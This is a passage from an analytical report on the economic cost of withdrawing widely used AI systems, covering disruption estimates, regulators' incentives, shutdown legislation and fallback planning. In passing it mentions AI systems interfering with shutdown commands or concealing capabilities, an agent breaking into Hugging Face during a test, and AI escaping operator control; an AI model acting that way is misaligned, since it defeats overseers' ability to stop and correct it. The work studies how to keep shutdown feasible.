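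With these reservations, the regression can supply a range for *q*. If disorganization caused 16 to 40 of the 46 points, the same proportion of a 35 percent fall is 12 to 31 percent. In the third illustration ½ × *s* × *T* equals 1, so the disruption cost would also be 12 to 31 percent of a year's output. The estimate from working hours that Russian firms lost to missing materials is only 4 to 6 percent, but it leaves out plants that kept running slowly. The evidence is consistent with any figure from about 5 to 30 percent. With these values of *s* and *T*, disorganization alone would probably cause a loss of less than 35 percent.

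### The forgone benefit

The forgone benefit comes on top of the disruption cost. If *g* is the system's lasting gain, as a fraction of the output it coordinates, and *L* is the number of years it stays off, then

forgone benefit = *s* × *g* × *L*

Suppose *g* is 4 percent, as in the distributor example. A system that coordinates a tenth of the economy is then worth 0.4 percent of output a year. With a good fallback, the benefit forgone in a month is 0.033 percent of annual output, four times the disruption cost. With a poor fallback, the forgone benefit takes two and a half years to equal the disruption cost. In the Soviet case it takes about 22 years, though a system that ran two-fifths of an economy would probably be worth more than 4 percent of the output it coordinated.

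Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) measured one part of the forgone benefit directly in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, using online experiments to find how much money Americans would accept to go without AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 and the median only $11.40, so a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the value. For 115 million users, the total is $172 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of GDP.

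According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, people who accept the money also save whatever they were paying for the service. Their answers should therefore measure the benefit they get beyond its price.

These figures cover consumers, so they leave out most of what a distributor would lose. Each person also imagined giving up AI alone, while banks, shops and colleagues kept theirs. Losing it together could be worse, because nobody could turn to a friend who still had access. It could also be easier in one respect, because if every country withdrew a model, no firm would fall behind foreign competitors through lost access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that when a single country loses access to advanced models, its firms do fall behind, and they become easier targets for cyberattacks. Even if every country withdrew a model, attackers who had kept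 a copy would still have an advantage.

### Planners and AI systems compared

The third illustration is relevant only if losing an AI system would resemble losing the planners. Six features of AI systems help determine whether it would, and they affect different parts of the formula.

| Feature | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Prices, contracts and ownership survive | Lower *q*, *m* and *T* |
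| The system can be switched back on | Lower *T* |
| AI mostly informs, while planners could compel | Lower *q* |
| AI may concentrate suppliers | Higher *q* and *m* |
| AI may hold the only working knowledge of a network | Higher *q* and *T* |
| AI may do the bargaining | Higher *q* |

The biggest difference is that market institutions survive when an AI system is withdrawn. In 1996 the World Bank called its report on the transition "From Plan to Market". Blanchard and Kremer thought that "From Plan and Plan Institutions to Market and Market Institutions" would have been more accurate. A supermarket whose distributor has switched off its AI planner can still see from prices what is scarce, pay another wholesaler to deliver, and sue a supplier that breaks an agreement.

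Contracts help only if they specify what people will need to know. A yearly contract with a dairy may set a price and leave the quantities to daily orders from the AI system. If the system were withdrawn, the contract would still be in force, but someone would have to decide how much milk to order.

Restarting the system puts a limit on *T* that the transition countries did not have. It also gives suppliers a reason to stay, because they expect the relationship to continue. However, the limit disappears if the system is too dangerous to use again, and hoping for a restart can increase a company's losses. In Eslamimehr's simulations, companies that kept working with the fallback until the court order ended lost 12 to 40 percent more than those that chose the best alternative. By the time it is clear that a system will not return, a company may have lost a year it could have spent installing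 a replacement.

The difference in coercion matters because output in Blanchard and Kremer's first two models falls only once the government can no longer make suppliers deliver. An AI planner that recommends a supplier never had that power, so switching it off does not free the supplier from any obligation. Buyers lose information, so they make mistakes and search for longer, but a mill that was willing to sell them steel before the shutdown will usually still be willing afterward.

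A dominant ordering platform could acquire a weaker version of the planners' power. Suppose it ranks suppliers by reliability, and a supplier that misses deliveries loses most of its customers. Suppliers would then have a strong reason to deliver even without a detailed contract. Blanchard and Kremer cite theoretical work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet in which a planner can achieve an efficient result without knowing each participant's costs, provided that nobody can refuse to take part. A platform that suppliers cannot realistically leave nearly meets that condition. Withdrawing the platform would remove the penalty for missed deliveries as well as the information the platform provides.

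AI could also make trading partners harder to replace. If software sends every buyer to the cheapest reliable producer, the others may close, and the economy would resemble the Soviet one, where planners deliberately relied on a few specialized plants. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that widespread use of similar systems can lead to correlated decisions, but that diversification and redundancy can offset this. AI could instead make trading partners easier to replace, since negotiating agents like Walmart's let a firm deal with more small suppliers. There is too little evidence to tell which effect is larger.

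Knowledge of the network could disappear with the system. Under planning, a factory's only customer was often a central trade organization. When that organization vanished, the factory had no record of who used its products. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which fully automated companies trade with one another in a "production web" and auditors learn little because there is no paper trail that people can read. Today's planning software, by contrast, usually stores orders, stock levels and delivery promises in ordinary databases, which would survive a withdrawal. But the reasons for its decisions, such as why it orders extra milk from one dairy before a holiday, might be lost.

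Firms also adapt to a coordinator, and their precautions may be the wrong ones once it is gone. Blanchard and Kremer mention an industrial firm that kept pigs because it could not rely on food deliveries for its workers. After the transition it could buy food in a market, but it might no longer get an engine part that a friend in the ministry used to secure. A distributor with an AI planner may likewise be well protected against a sudden rise in demand but have no plan for losing the planner's forecasts.

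The case for a higher *q* is strongest where AI agents negotiate with one another. Blanchard and Kremer showed that production can fail because firms bargain for themselves, even if suppliers have nowhere else to sell. If agents had found a way around such problems, people might not be able to do the same. Still, people in market economies bargained reasonably well before AI. The losses would probably be greatest in deals that are too small or too frequent for human negotiators, as in *TASRA*'s production web, where companies gain an advantage from faster deals.

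The three differences that reduce the estimate already describe most firms. The features that raise it are mostly hypothetical, although a few companies have started to use negotiating agents. With *s* still at 40 percent and *m* at 2, because *q* now covers only the firms that lost the system, the cost is 4 percent of annual output if the differences reduce *q* to 10 percent and *T* to one year. If AI has also concentrated suppliers and taken over knowledge and bargaining, *q* might be 20 percent and *T* two years, and the cost would be 16 percent. These inputs are guesses, but even the higher result is less than half of the Soviet figure. The end of planning is therefore a better guide to how coordination can fail than to how much output a market economy would lose.

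### Other estimates

Economists who study blackouts use a different method. They multiply the electricity that customers did not receive by an estimate of what each unit was worth to them, called the value of lost load. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook on loss of control for the safety organization Apollo Research, apply this to a scenario in which AI systems that run the power grid cause blackouts. They assume that 5 to 15 percent of demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months:

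82 million megawatt-hours × $10,000 ≈ $0.8 trillion

246 million megawatt-hours × $15,000 ≈ $3.7 trillion

The playbook prints the lower figure as $0.82 billion, evidently by mistake. The midpoint, $2.26 trillion, is about 2 percent of a year's world output, or twice the share in the poor-fallback illustration.

The method doesn't require guessing *q* and *m*, because the value of lost load already reflects how badly customers cope. But Stix and colleagues apply values from outages of 8 to 16 hours to an outage of three months. In three months, some customers would buy generators, which would lower the cost of each missing unit, and others would go bankrupt, which would raise it. Applying the method to AI would require a value for each missing forecast or order, and nobody seems to have measured one.

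Stix and colleagues also estimate the cost of shutting down *TASRA*'s production web. Their figure is the closest thing to a direct estimate for a large withdrawal. *TASRA* describes the result of a shutdown, even in the best case, as "decades of economic dislocation, deprivation, and possibly famine". Stix and colleagues base their figure on the 15 percent fall in world output between 1929 and 1932. The same percentage fall today would be $16.7 trillion.

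That is almost the same depth as in the Soviet illustration, where *s* × *q* is 14 percent. The totals differ because Stix and colleagues count one year of loss at the bottom, whereas the formula adds up five years of shrinking losses and would give about $39 trillion for the whole world. Both depths are assumptions, so their similarity is not independent support for either. The Great Depression is also a poor match, because companies still knew who their suppliers were even as banks failed and demand collapsed. Stix and colleagues call their estimate extremely conservative, because it covers three years of a disruption that is supposed to last for decades.

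In *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn*, the insurance market Lloyd's uses a scenario to estimate what a cyberattack on a major payment system would cost the world over five years. The average across three levels of severity is $3.5 trillion, and the mildest costs $2.2 trillion. If output recovered in a straight line over those five years, a $3.5 trillion loss would mean an initial fall of about 1.3 percent in world output. Like a coordinating AI system, a payment system costs users little, and nearly all of them need it.

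Among work published in 2026, Eslamimehr's model comes closest to representing a withdrawal, although its components need not use AI. Its three companies are synthetic, with data calibrated to public benchmarks. With the best available response, the model's bank lost $464 million on average, its phone operator $447 million and its airline $345 million. The bank had a 1 percent chance of losing more than $1.2 billion.

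The airline is the most relevant case, because it lost the software that calculates seat availability for pricing and for rebooking passengers after disruptions. Eslamimehr assumes staff could rebook passengers at roughly 45 percent of normal capability. The fallbacks also broke down more often than the systems they replaced. At the bank, expected downtime rose from 178 to 467 minutes a year.

Outages caused only a small part of the losses. At the bank they accounted for about 10 percent, while departing customers and the cost of replacing their deposits made up 59 percent. At the airline, 82 percent came from weaker pricing and rebooking and from the delayed launch of a new product. A company that counts only hours of downtime would miss most of its loss. But the economy would lose less than the company, because customers who leave one bank take their money to another. Delayed launches are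 closer to forgone benefit than to disruption.

No one appears to have published an estimate in 2026 of what withdrawing a coordinating AI system would cost an economy. Artemis, an insurance trade publication, reports that the risk-modelling company CyberCube expects insurers to need explicit models of failures at AI providers if AI becomes core infrastructure. Such models would need data on which firms rely on which provider and how long each firm could manage without it.

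## Why people with the power to switch off may not use it

A regulator who knows what a withdrawal would cost still has to decide whether the danger justifies it. Let *p* be the probability that an AI system will do serious harm if it stays in use, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of withdrawal, including the forgone benefit. If withdrawal would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

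*p* × *H* > *C*

so the regulator should act once *p* is above *C*/*H*.

Suppose the harm would equal a year's output. If withdrawal costs 1 percent of annual output, as in the poor-fallback illustration, the threshold for withdrawing the system is a 1 percent chance of harm. If withdrawal costs 35 percent, as in the Soviet illustration, the threshold is 35 percent. The regulator therefore needs much stronger evidence before acting when the economy depends more on the system, even if the system is equally dangerous.

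Suppose the regulator starts with *p* at 0.5 percent. Inspectors then find independent warning signs, each five times as likely to appear in a system that will do serious harm as in one that will not.

| Warning signs | Probability of serious harm | Withdraw if it costs 1%? | Withdraw if it costs 35%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | No | No |
| 1 | 2.5% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 11% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 39% | Yes | Yes |

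Waiting for more evidence can make the decision harder, because dependence may grow in the meantime. If *C* starts at 1 percent and rises by half each year, the threshold is about 8 percent after five years and 38 percent after nine.

The threshold also depends heavily on *H*, the size of the harm. If the harm would equal 50 years of output, even a withdrawal costing 35 percent of a year's output is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 0.7 percent. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale therefore have reason to withdraw a system that others would keep, even if everyone agrees on the cost. If the harm would equal only a fifth of a year's output, the same withdrawal is not worthwhile even when the harm is certain.

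Withdrawal may also remove only part of the risk. If other companies keep using equally dangerous systems and one company's withdrawal only halves the probability of harm, the threshold for withdrawing doubles, from 1 to 2 percent or from 35 to 70 percent.

### Who gets the blame

The rule assumes that the person deciding counts every cost equally, whoever bears it. An official may care more about blame. Suppose failing to prevent a disaster would bring twice as much blame as an unnecessary withdrawal. If everyone learned afterwards whether the system had been dangerous, an official who wanted to minimize expected blame would withdraw it once *p* passed one-third. But no disaster follows a successful withdrawal, so the public may think it was unnecessary too. An official who expects the same blame for any withdrawal would wait until *p* passed one-half, even if *C*/*H* were 1 percent.

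Fear of blame can also make officials too cautious about approving new products. Economists have long argued that drug regulators approve medicines too slowly, because the public notices patients harmed by a bad drug but not those who died waiting for a good one. But an unapproved drug has no users yet. Once a system is in use, the same fear can discourage officials from withdrawing it, because its users know exactly what they would lose, while the people its withdrawal would protect usually don't know that they would benefit.

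The blog post *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* similarly argues that a shutdown would impose specific losses on shareholders, employees and customers, while protecting everyone else from an uncertain disaster. The people in charge can also always find a reason to wait for one more analysis. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. By the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket.

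The post's main example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days under pressure from employees and investors. The board had the formal power to remove him but could not make the decision last. One reader objected that the board had some support at first and lost it by failing to give a good reason. If so, an official with clear evidence could withstand the pressure. The case fits both explanations, and dismissing an executive is only loosely comparable to shutting down software.

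*Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about what it calls "un-unpluggability", asks who the "we" in its title is. Once other valuable things depend on a system, removing it damages them, which gives the people who value them a reason to resist. If a regulator orders a distributor to switch off its AI planner, the distributor, the supermarkets it supplies and the software company will all object. The post predicts that resistance will come as much from emotional attachment to AI as from economic dependence, but people seem more likely to become attached to a chatbot than to software that orders groceries.

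*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and companies that profit from AI will have more money to influence the law. People might keep the legal right to withdraw a system but lose their influence over the institutions that would have to do it.

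Sienicki and Sienicki divide this kind of process into separate steps: important authority passes to AI, people lose meaningful influence, and then they lose any realistic way to get it back. They stress that evidence for one step does not establish the next. Companies' use of AI planners is at most evidence for the first step. The withdrawals of 2026 show that governments can still overrule a major AI company, at least when good substitutes exist.

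### Rivals and careless developers

A country that withdraws a system alone may lose business to countries that keep it. Suppose two countries use the same dangerous system. If both keep it, each expects to lose 3 percent of its output to the harm it causes. Each withdrawal removes half of that expected loss for both countries but costs the withdrawing country 1 percent of its output. A country that withdraws alone also loses business worth another 1 percent to its rival. The table shows one country's expected result, as a percentage of its output.

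| | Rival withdraws | Rival keeps the system |
|---|---|---|
| Country withdraws | −1 | −3.5 |
| Country keeps the system | −0.5 | −3 |

The country loses less by keeping the system, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both keep it and lose 3 percent, when they could have withdrawn it together and lost 1 percent.

If most of the harm from continuing to use a system would fall on the country using it, for instance because the system handles supply orders for its hospitals, withdrawing it can be worthwhile even if other countries keep theirs. Governments can also agree to withdraw their systems, and each can threaten to resume use if another does.

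Developers may take less care if they expect regulators to leave their systems on. Suppose a safety check costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a dangerous flaw from 3 percent to 1 percent, and a shutdown would cost the developer $5 billion. If every dangerous flaw leads to a shutdown, the check saves an expected $100 million, so a developer that considers only its own costs will pay for it. If the developer expects regulators to act on only one flaw in five, the expected saving falls to $20 million, which is less than the check costs.

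Banks that governments consider too big to fail create the same problem, a comparison both blog posts make. Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the US government rescued the insurer AIG the next day because it feared the damage from another failure. Lenders who expect such rescues have less reason to charge risky banks more, and the banks have less reason to be careful. Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter tested this on German banks in a 2012 study, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*. They estimated that a large increase in a bank's expectation of rescue (two standard deviations) raised its probability of serious trouble from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

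The comparison is imperfect because a bank rescue pays creditors who would otherwise lose money. A regulator who leaves an AI system on protects the developer's revenue, but customers can still leave and injured people can sue. The effect on developers may therefore be weaker, and nobody appears to have measured it. However, *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that competition for market share gives developers an incentive to encourage dependence.

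### Two costly withdrawals that happened

Governments do sometimes withdraw things that are expensive to lose. In March 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight-control software had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries.

By January 2020 Boeing had put its costs at $18.6 billion, including compensation for airlines and the expense of slower production. Southwest Airlines, which had 34 MAX aircraft, said the grounding reduced its 2019 operating income by $828 million. Boeing also stopped building the MAX for about four months, which hurt its suppliers. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said the company's troubles could take as much as half a percentage point off American growth in 2020. The pandemic then cut air travel so sharply that airlines hardly needed the aircraft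 in the last months of the grounding.

Airlines had good substitutes for the MAX, partly because only 387 were in service worldwide, a small part of the global fleet. They kept older planes flying for longer, leased others and cancelled some flights. Boeing's $18.6 billion cost was less than 0.1% of a year's American output, and part of it was compensation to other companies.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have acted earlier. After the first crash, in October 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Its reasoning had some basis, because the estimate covered some 45 years and the agency expected a fix within months. But the second crash came less than five months after the first.

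Competition between countries did not prevent the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, and may have hastened it. China acted the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later and the United States the day after that. An airline that kept flying the MAX could not have taken it into countries that had banned it, and many passengers would have refused to board. The United States, which had the most to lose because Boeing is American, was among the last to act.

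Japan gave up much more after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Its 54 reactors had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, and by May 2012 all of them were offline. Two ran again from July 2012 until September 2013, and then the country had no nuclear power until August 2015. Only 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2025.

Utilities ran gas, oil and coal plants harder to replace the lost electricity, and customers used less. Japan's economy ministry estimated that the extra fuel cost ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 financial year, about 0.7 percent of GDP. Most of that was forgone benefit, because the fallback plants already existed and the country had little disruption after the first summer.

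Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that the withdrawal raised electricity prices, which led people to use less heating in cold weather. They estimated that this caused more deaths than the accident. *C* therefore has to include harm to people as well as lost output.

Japan's reactors went offline after the Fukushima accident without one order covering them all. Each had to stop for a routine inspection about every 13 months, and local opposition and new safety requirements then kept them from restarting. Officials who wanted to keep a reactor off could withhold approval, so the burden of making a controversial decision fell on those who wanted it back on. An AI licence that expired unless a regulator renewed it would shift the burden in the same way.

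Both withdrawals followed disasters that had made the danger obvious, and both had fallbacks that kept costs below 1 percent of a year's national output. They are good evidence that governments will accept losses in the billions after people have died. They are only weak evidence that governments would act on a warning alone or accept a cost of 35 percent. The closures during the Covid-19 pandemic show that governments will sometimes tolerate much larger losses. British output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020, although people would have stayed at home to some extent without orders.

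### What the law allows in December 2026

Three bills in the US Congress would make it easier to stop AI systems, but none has become law. The European Union already has rules on stopping and recalling them.

| Law or bill | Status | Main provision | Does it require anyone to weigh disruption costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | The government could order a slowdown or shutdown | Partly: the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules, but not when issuing an emergency order |
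| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House | National standards for tracking and controlling AI agents | Not according to its sponsors' summary |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate; later introduced in the House | Developers of the most advanced models would have to build an off switch | No such duty in press accounts |
| EU AI Act | In force, with some rules phased in | Authorities can order a system's withdrawal or recall | Not by name, but measures must be proportionate |

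Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. At the end of November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A typical planning-software company would fall below those thresholds, but the company that provides the model behind its product might meet them.

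A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill was introduced, would require these companies to be able to cut off users or shut a system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. In doing so, it would have to consider gradual measures, such as moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

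By contrast, the department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, so a high probability of future harm would not be enough. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, as well as a system interfering with a shutdown command or concealing what it can do. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the department would not have to compare the danger with the cost of disruption.

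A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The company's customers would have no right to ask. The company would only have to tell them, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. A distributor could therefore lose its planner without any formal chance to explain what that would do to its supermarkets.

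The bill also has gaps. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast points out that this breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Lieu also told CNBC that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in an interview reposted by his office as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

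Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the federal standards agency, NIST, would develop guidance on how organizations can find the agents on their networks and revoke their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to follow such safeguards when they buy or deploy agents. The bill would help a distributor find every agent it might need to switch off, a task that took the Pentagon months.

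Senator John Kennedy tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, arguing that regulating something "so pervasive as AI throughout our economy" required hearings and debate, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Paul was objecting to a rushed law rather than a particular shutdown, but his argument shows how widespread use can become a reason to delay even creating the power to switch AI off. Kennedy said he saw no appetite for regulation among Senate Republicans. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced the House version on 24 September.

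Legal authority to order a shutdown is also of limited use without a quick way to enforce it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

The EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, to mean stopping further supply of a system. A "recall" includes disabling systems that customers already use. National authorities can order either one if a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and the company has at most 15 working days to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

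High-risk systems face stricter rules. The people overseeing them must be able to stop them safely, and a provider that finds that its system doesn't comply must fix, disable, withdraw or recall it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for most uses. The high-risk category includes AI safety components in road traffic and in electricity, gas and water supply, but a grocery distributor's planning system would normally fall outside it.

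EU law on product safety enforcement requires authorities to act proportionately. A company could therefore argue that a sudden recall would be disproportionate because it would leave shops without food. The AI Act does not specify how an authority should weigh that loss against the danger posed by the system.

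## What keeps withdrawal affordable

The less a withdrawal costs, the less evidence of danger a regulator needs to justify it. Companies that use AI systems determine much of that cost in advance by what they keep running, what they practise and where they store their records.

### Older software and practice without the AI

An older model or a simpler program that can take over the same day reduces the initial loss of output and the time to recover. It can also reduce the forgone benefit. Suppose again that the distributor delivers 104 truckloads a day with its AI planner and could sustain 100 without it. If last year's model can sustain 103, switching off the new one lowers sustained deliveries by one truckload a day instead of four.

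Most of the expense is in keeping the fallback up to date. Someone has to add new products, prices and warehouses to it, and instructions written for one language model may need rewriting for another. The cheapest test is to run the fallback every night on that day's data and compare its orders with the orders actually sent. A stricter test is to let it run a single warehouse for a week.

Going back to old software without testing it can make things worse. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital had new code on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began sending unintended orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the other seven, which then malfunctioned too. Forty-five minutes of faulty trading cost the firm more than $460 million.

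The older model may also share the flaw that made the newer one dangerous. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for AI developers, notes that a company may have to remove earlier versions as well if it can't tell whether going back would solve the problem. A distributor would then need a program without AI, such as the old two-number stock rule.

Drills with the system off help preserve manual skills and reveal which have been lost. Suppose the distributor has ten warehouses and each spends four days a year planning by hand. If deliveries from a warehouse fall by 10 percent on those days, the company delivers 40 fewer truckloads a year, about 0.1 percent of the total, and pays some overtime.

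A one-day drill proves little, however, because most of that day's work follows from decisions the AI planner has already made. Staff need to plan for at least a week, until they are handling fresh food they ordered themselves. They can do this on paper first, while the planner keeps running, and compare the two plans.

The evidence for drills is indirect. Airline pilots had finer manual control if they flew by hand more often, but nobody seems to have tested whether drills preserve delivery planners' skills. Even monthly drills can't make manual work fast enough for a company that has outgrown it, such as one that has nine planners and would need thirty to plan by hand.

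### Records and spare stock

A readable list of open orders, stock and promises to customers saves time in the first days after withdrawal. If AI agents negotiate with suppliers, the list should include the terms they agreed. A nightly export to a spreadsheet costs very little, and the failures at Southwest and Delta show how expensive it is to lose track of operations. The distributor should store the file somewhere its AI provider doesn't control.

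Portable data also shortens the move to another system. But a company that uses a model over the internet can usually take only its own data and settings, because the provider keeps the model. An export won't include the planner's reasons for its decisions either.

Spare stock gives people time to correct their mistakes. Three extra days of stock is worth about 0.8 percent of a year's sales. If holding stock costs a fifth of its value each year, the distributor pays about 0.16 percent of annual revenue for the extra stock. Three days' deliveries is also 300 truckloads, the same as the shortfall from disruption in the earlier example, so in principle the stock could cover all of it.

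In practice the extra stock would cover less, because some of it would be in the wrong products, milk and bread don't keep, and a full warehouse doesn't help if nobody can schedule the trucks. Holding more stock also gives up part of what the distributor bought the AI for. A distributor could limit the expense by keeping extra stock only of essentials that last for months.

### A second provider

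Eslamimehr's simulations suggest that choosing, connecting and testing a new supplier's software can take more than a year. A distributor that already sends a tenth of its orders through a second provider has done most of that work. However, it pays for two contracts and two sets of connections, and it has to check that the second provider could handle the other nine-tenths at short notice.

The protection depends on whether the two providers can fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of being withdrawn in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 percent. If 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a shared cause, the chance is about 2.1 percent, more than eight times as high.

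The most obvious thing the two planners could share is the underlying model, and an order against it would stop both. Buyers may not know that their providers use the same one. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, warns in its *Orientierungshilfe KI* (2025) that it can be hard to tell whether a program calls an outside AI model at all. The distributor should therefore require its suppliers to name the models they use and to announce any change.

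Using two different models doesn't protect a company if regulators withdraw the whole class. Storing a model in the customer's own country doesn't help much either, because the company that runs it can still shut it down remotely, as NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out to British businesses. Gartner's *First Takes*, written after the US government suspended Claude Fable 5, advises companies to separate tasks that another model could do from those that only a leading model can do. The second kind may have to go back to people.

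An open-weight model on the distributor's own computers is harder to cut off, so it protects the distributor well if a provider goes bankrupt. But it also makes withdrawal harder for regulators if the open model is dangerous. O'Brien and his co-authors exclude such models from their plan because developers can't enforce restrictions on them.

### Withdrawing a system in stages

A company or regulator can withdraw a system in stages, by region, function or degree of autonomy. The distributor might first require a person to approve every order, then limit the planner to tinned goods, and finally switch it off. If it withdraws the planner one warehouse at a time, staff can apply what they learn at the first warehouse to the next, and warehouses that still have the planner can lend people and stock. If a regulator stages the withdrawal across an industry, companies don't all need the same consultants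 at the same time.

O'Brien and colleagues list many of the intermediate steps a developer can take. It can block particular users, limit how many requests they make, remove a capability, stop the model from acting on its own or forbid high-stakes uses. It can also keep a list of customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when others lose it. All of this requires knowing who the customers are, which Anthropic could not work out quickly enough when it had to suspend Fable.

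Staging leaves part of the danger in place for longer. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance each month of causing serious harm, and the chance falls in proportion as regions switch it off. Removing a tenth of the system at the start of each month leaves the equivalent of 4.5 months of full use, or roughly a 4.5 percent chance of harm. If staging cuts the cost of withdrawal from 1 percent of annual output to 0.5 percent, it is worthwhile only when

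harm < 0.5% ÷ 0.045 ≈ 11% of annual output

When the harm is greater, an immediate shutdown costs less. Withdrawing a system from some regions may also not reduce the risk in proportion, because a system that is trying to escape its operators' control could be almost as dangerous in one region as in ten. Exemptions can fail too. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company decides against keeping access for trusted customers because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

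The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows that a staged withdrawal is feasible when good substitutes exist, but nobody has published what the removal cost. The nearest precedent for a whole economy is China's gradual, dual-track reform, which may have gone well partly because Chinese industry was simple.

### Proposals to require a fallback

Hospitals have to maintain backup power, and American hospitals test their generators under load every month. A safe-fallback rule would apply the same principle to widely deployed AI. Before selling a model for an important use, a provider would have to agree with the customer on a replacement, usually a weaker model that both trusted more, or software without AI. They would test the switch in advance. If the provider later found the model dangerous, it would notify customers and redirect their requests to the replacement, with extra human supervision,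 until it had fixed the fault.

Such a rule would reduce the pressure to leave a dangerous model running. Its main difficulty is that the right replacement depends on the use. A grocery planner might fall back on last year's model, while a program that controls medication doses might need a nurse. A weaker model is also not necessarily safer, so someone has to establish separately that it is.

*Deployment Corrections*, an early statement of this idea, recommends that developers and customers in safety-critical fields agree on fallbacks and write them into their contracts, so that the developer is legally covered when it restricts a model. O'Brien and colleagues also predicted that restrictions would become harder to impose as more people depended on the models. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many people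 depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues cautioned that for some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, keeping AI out is better than having a fallback.

No country appears to have adopted a general rule of this kind. The EU AI Act lists backup plans as one possible way to make high-risk systems robust, but doesn't require a replacement that keeps the customer's work going. The shutdown bills before Congress mainly concern the power to stop a system.

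### Exit plans in finance

Banks and insurers already have duties much like these. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers their use of outside technology companies. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy that lets it stop using the service without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data, and test the plan.

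DORA also requires contracts to make the supplier return data in an accessible format if it goes bankrupt or the contract ends, and to keep providing a critical service for a transition period while the customer moves. In effect, the two sides agree in advance on a staged withdrawal, though their agreement could hardly bind a government that orders an immediate shutdown. A supplementary rule, reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, requires exit plans to be realistic and to allow for an unexpected end to the contract.

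The law also accounts for hidden dependence. Before signing a contract, a bank has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on closely connected suppliers. When European authorities decide which suppliers are critical to the sector, they count banks that depend on a supplier indirectly, through a subcontractor. They now oversee 19 such suppliers, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). The first list, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

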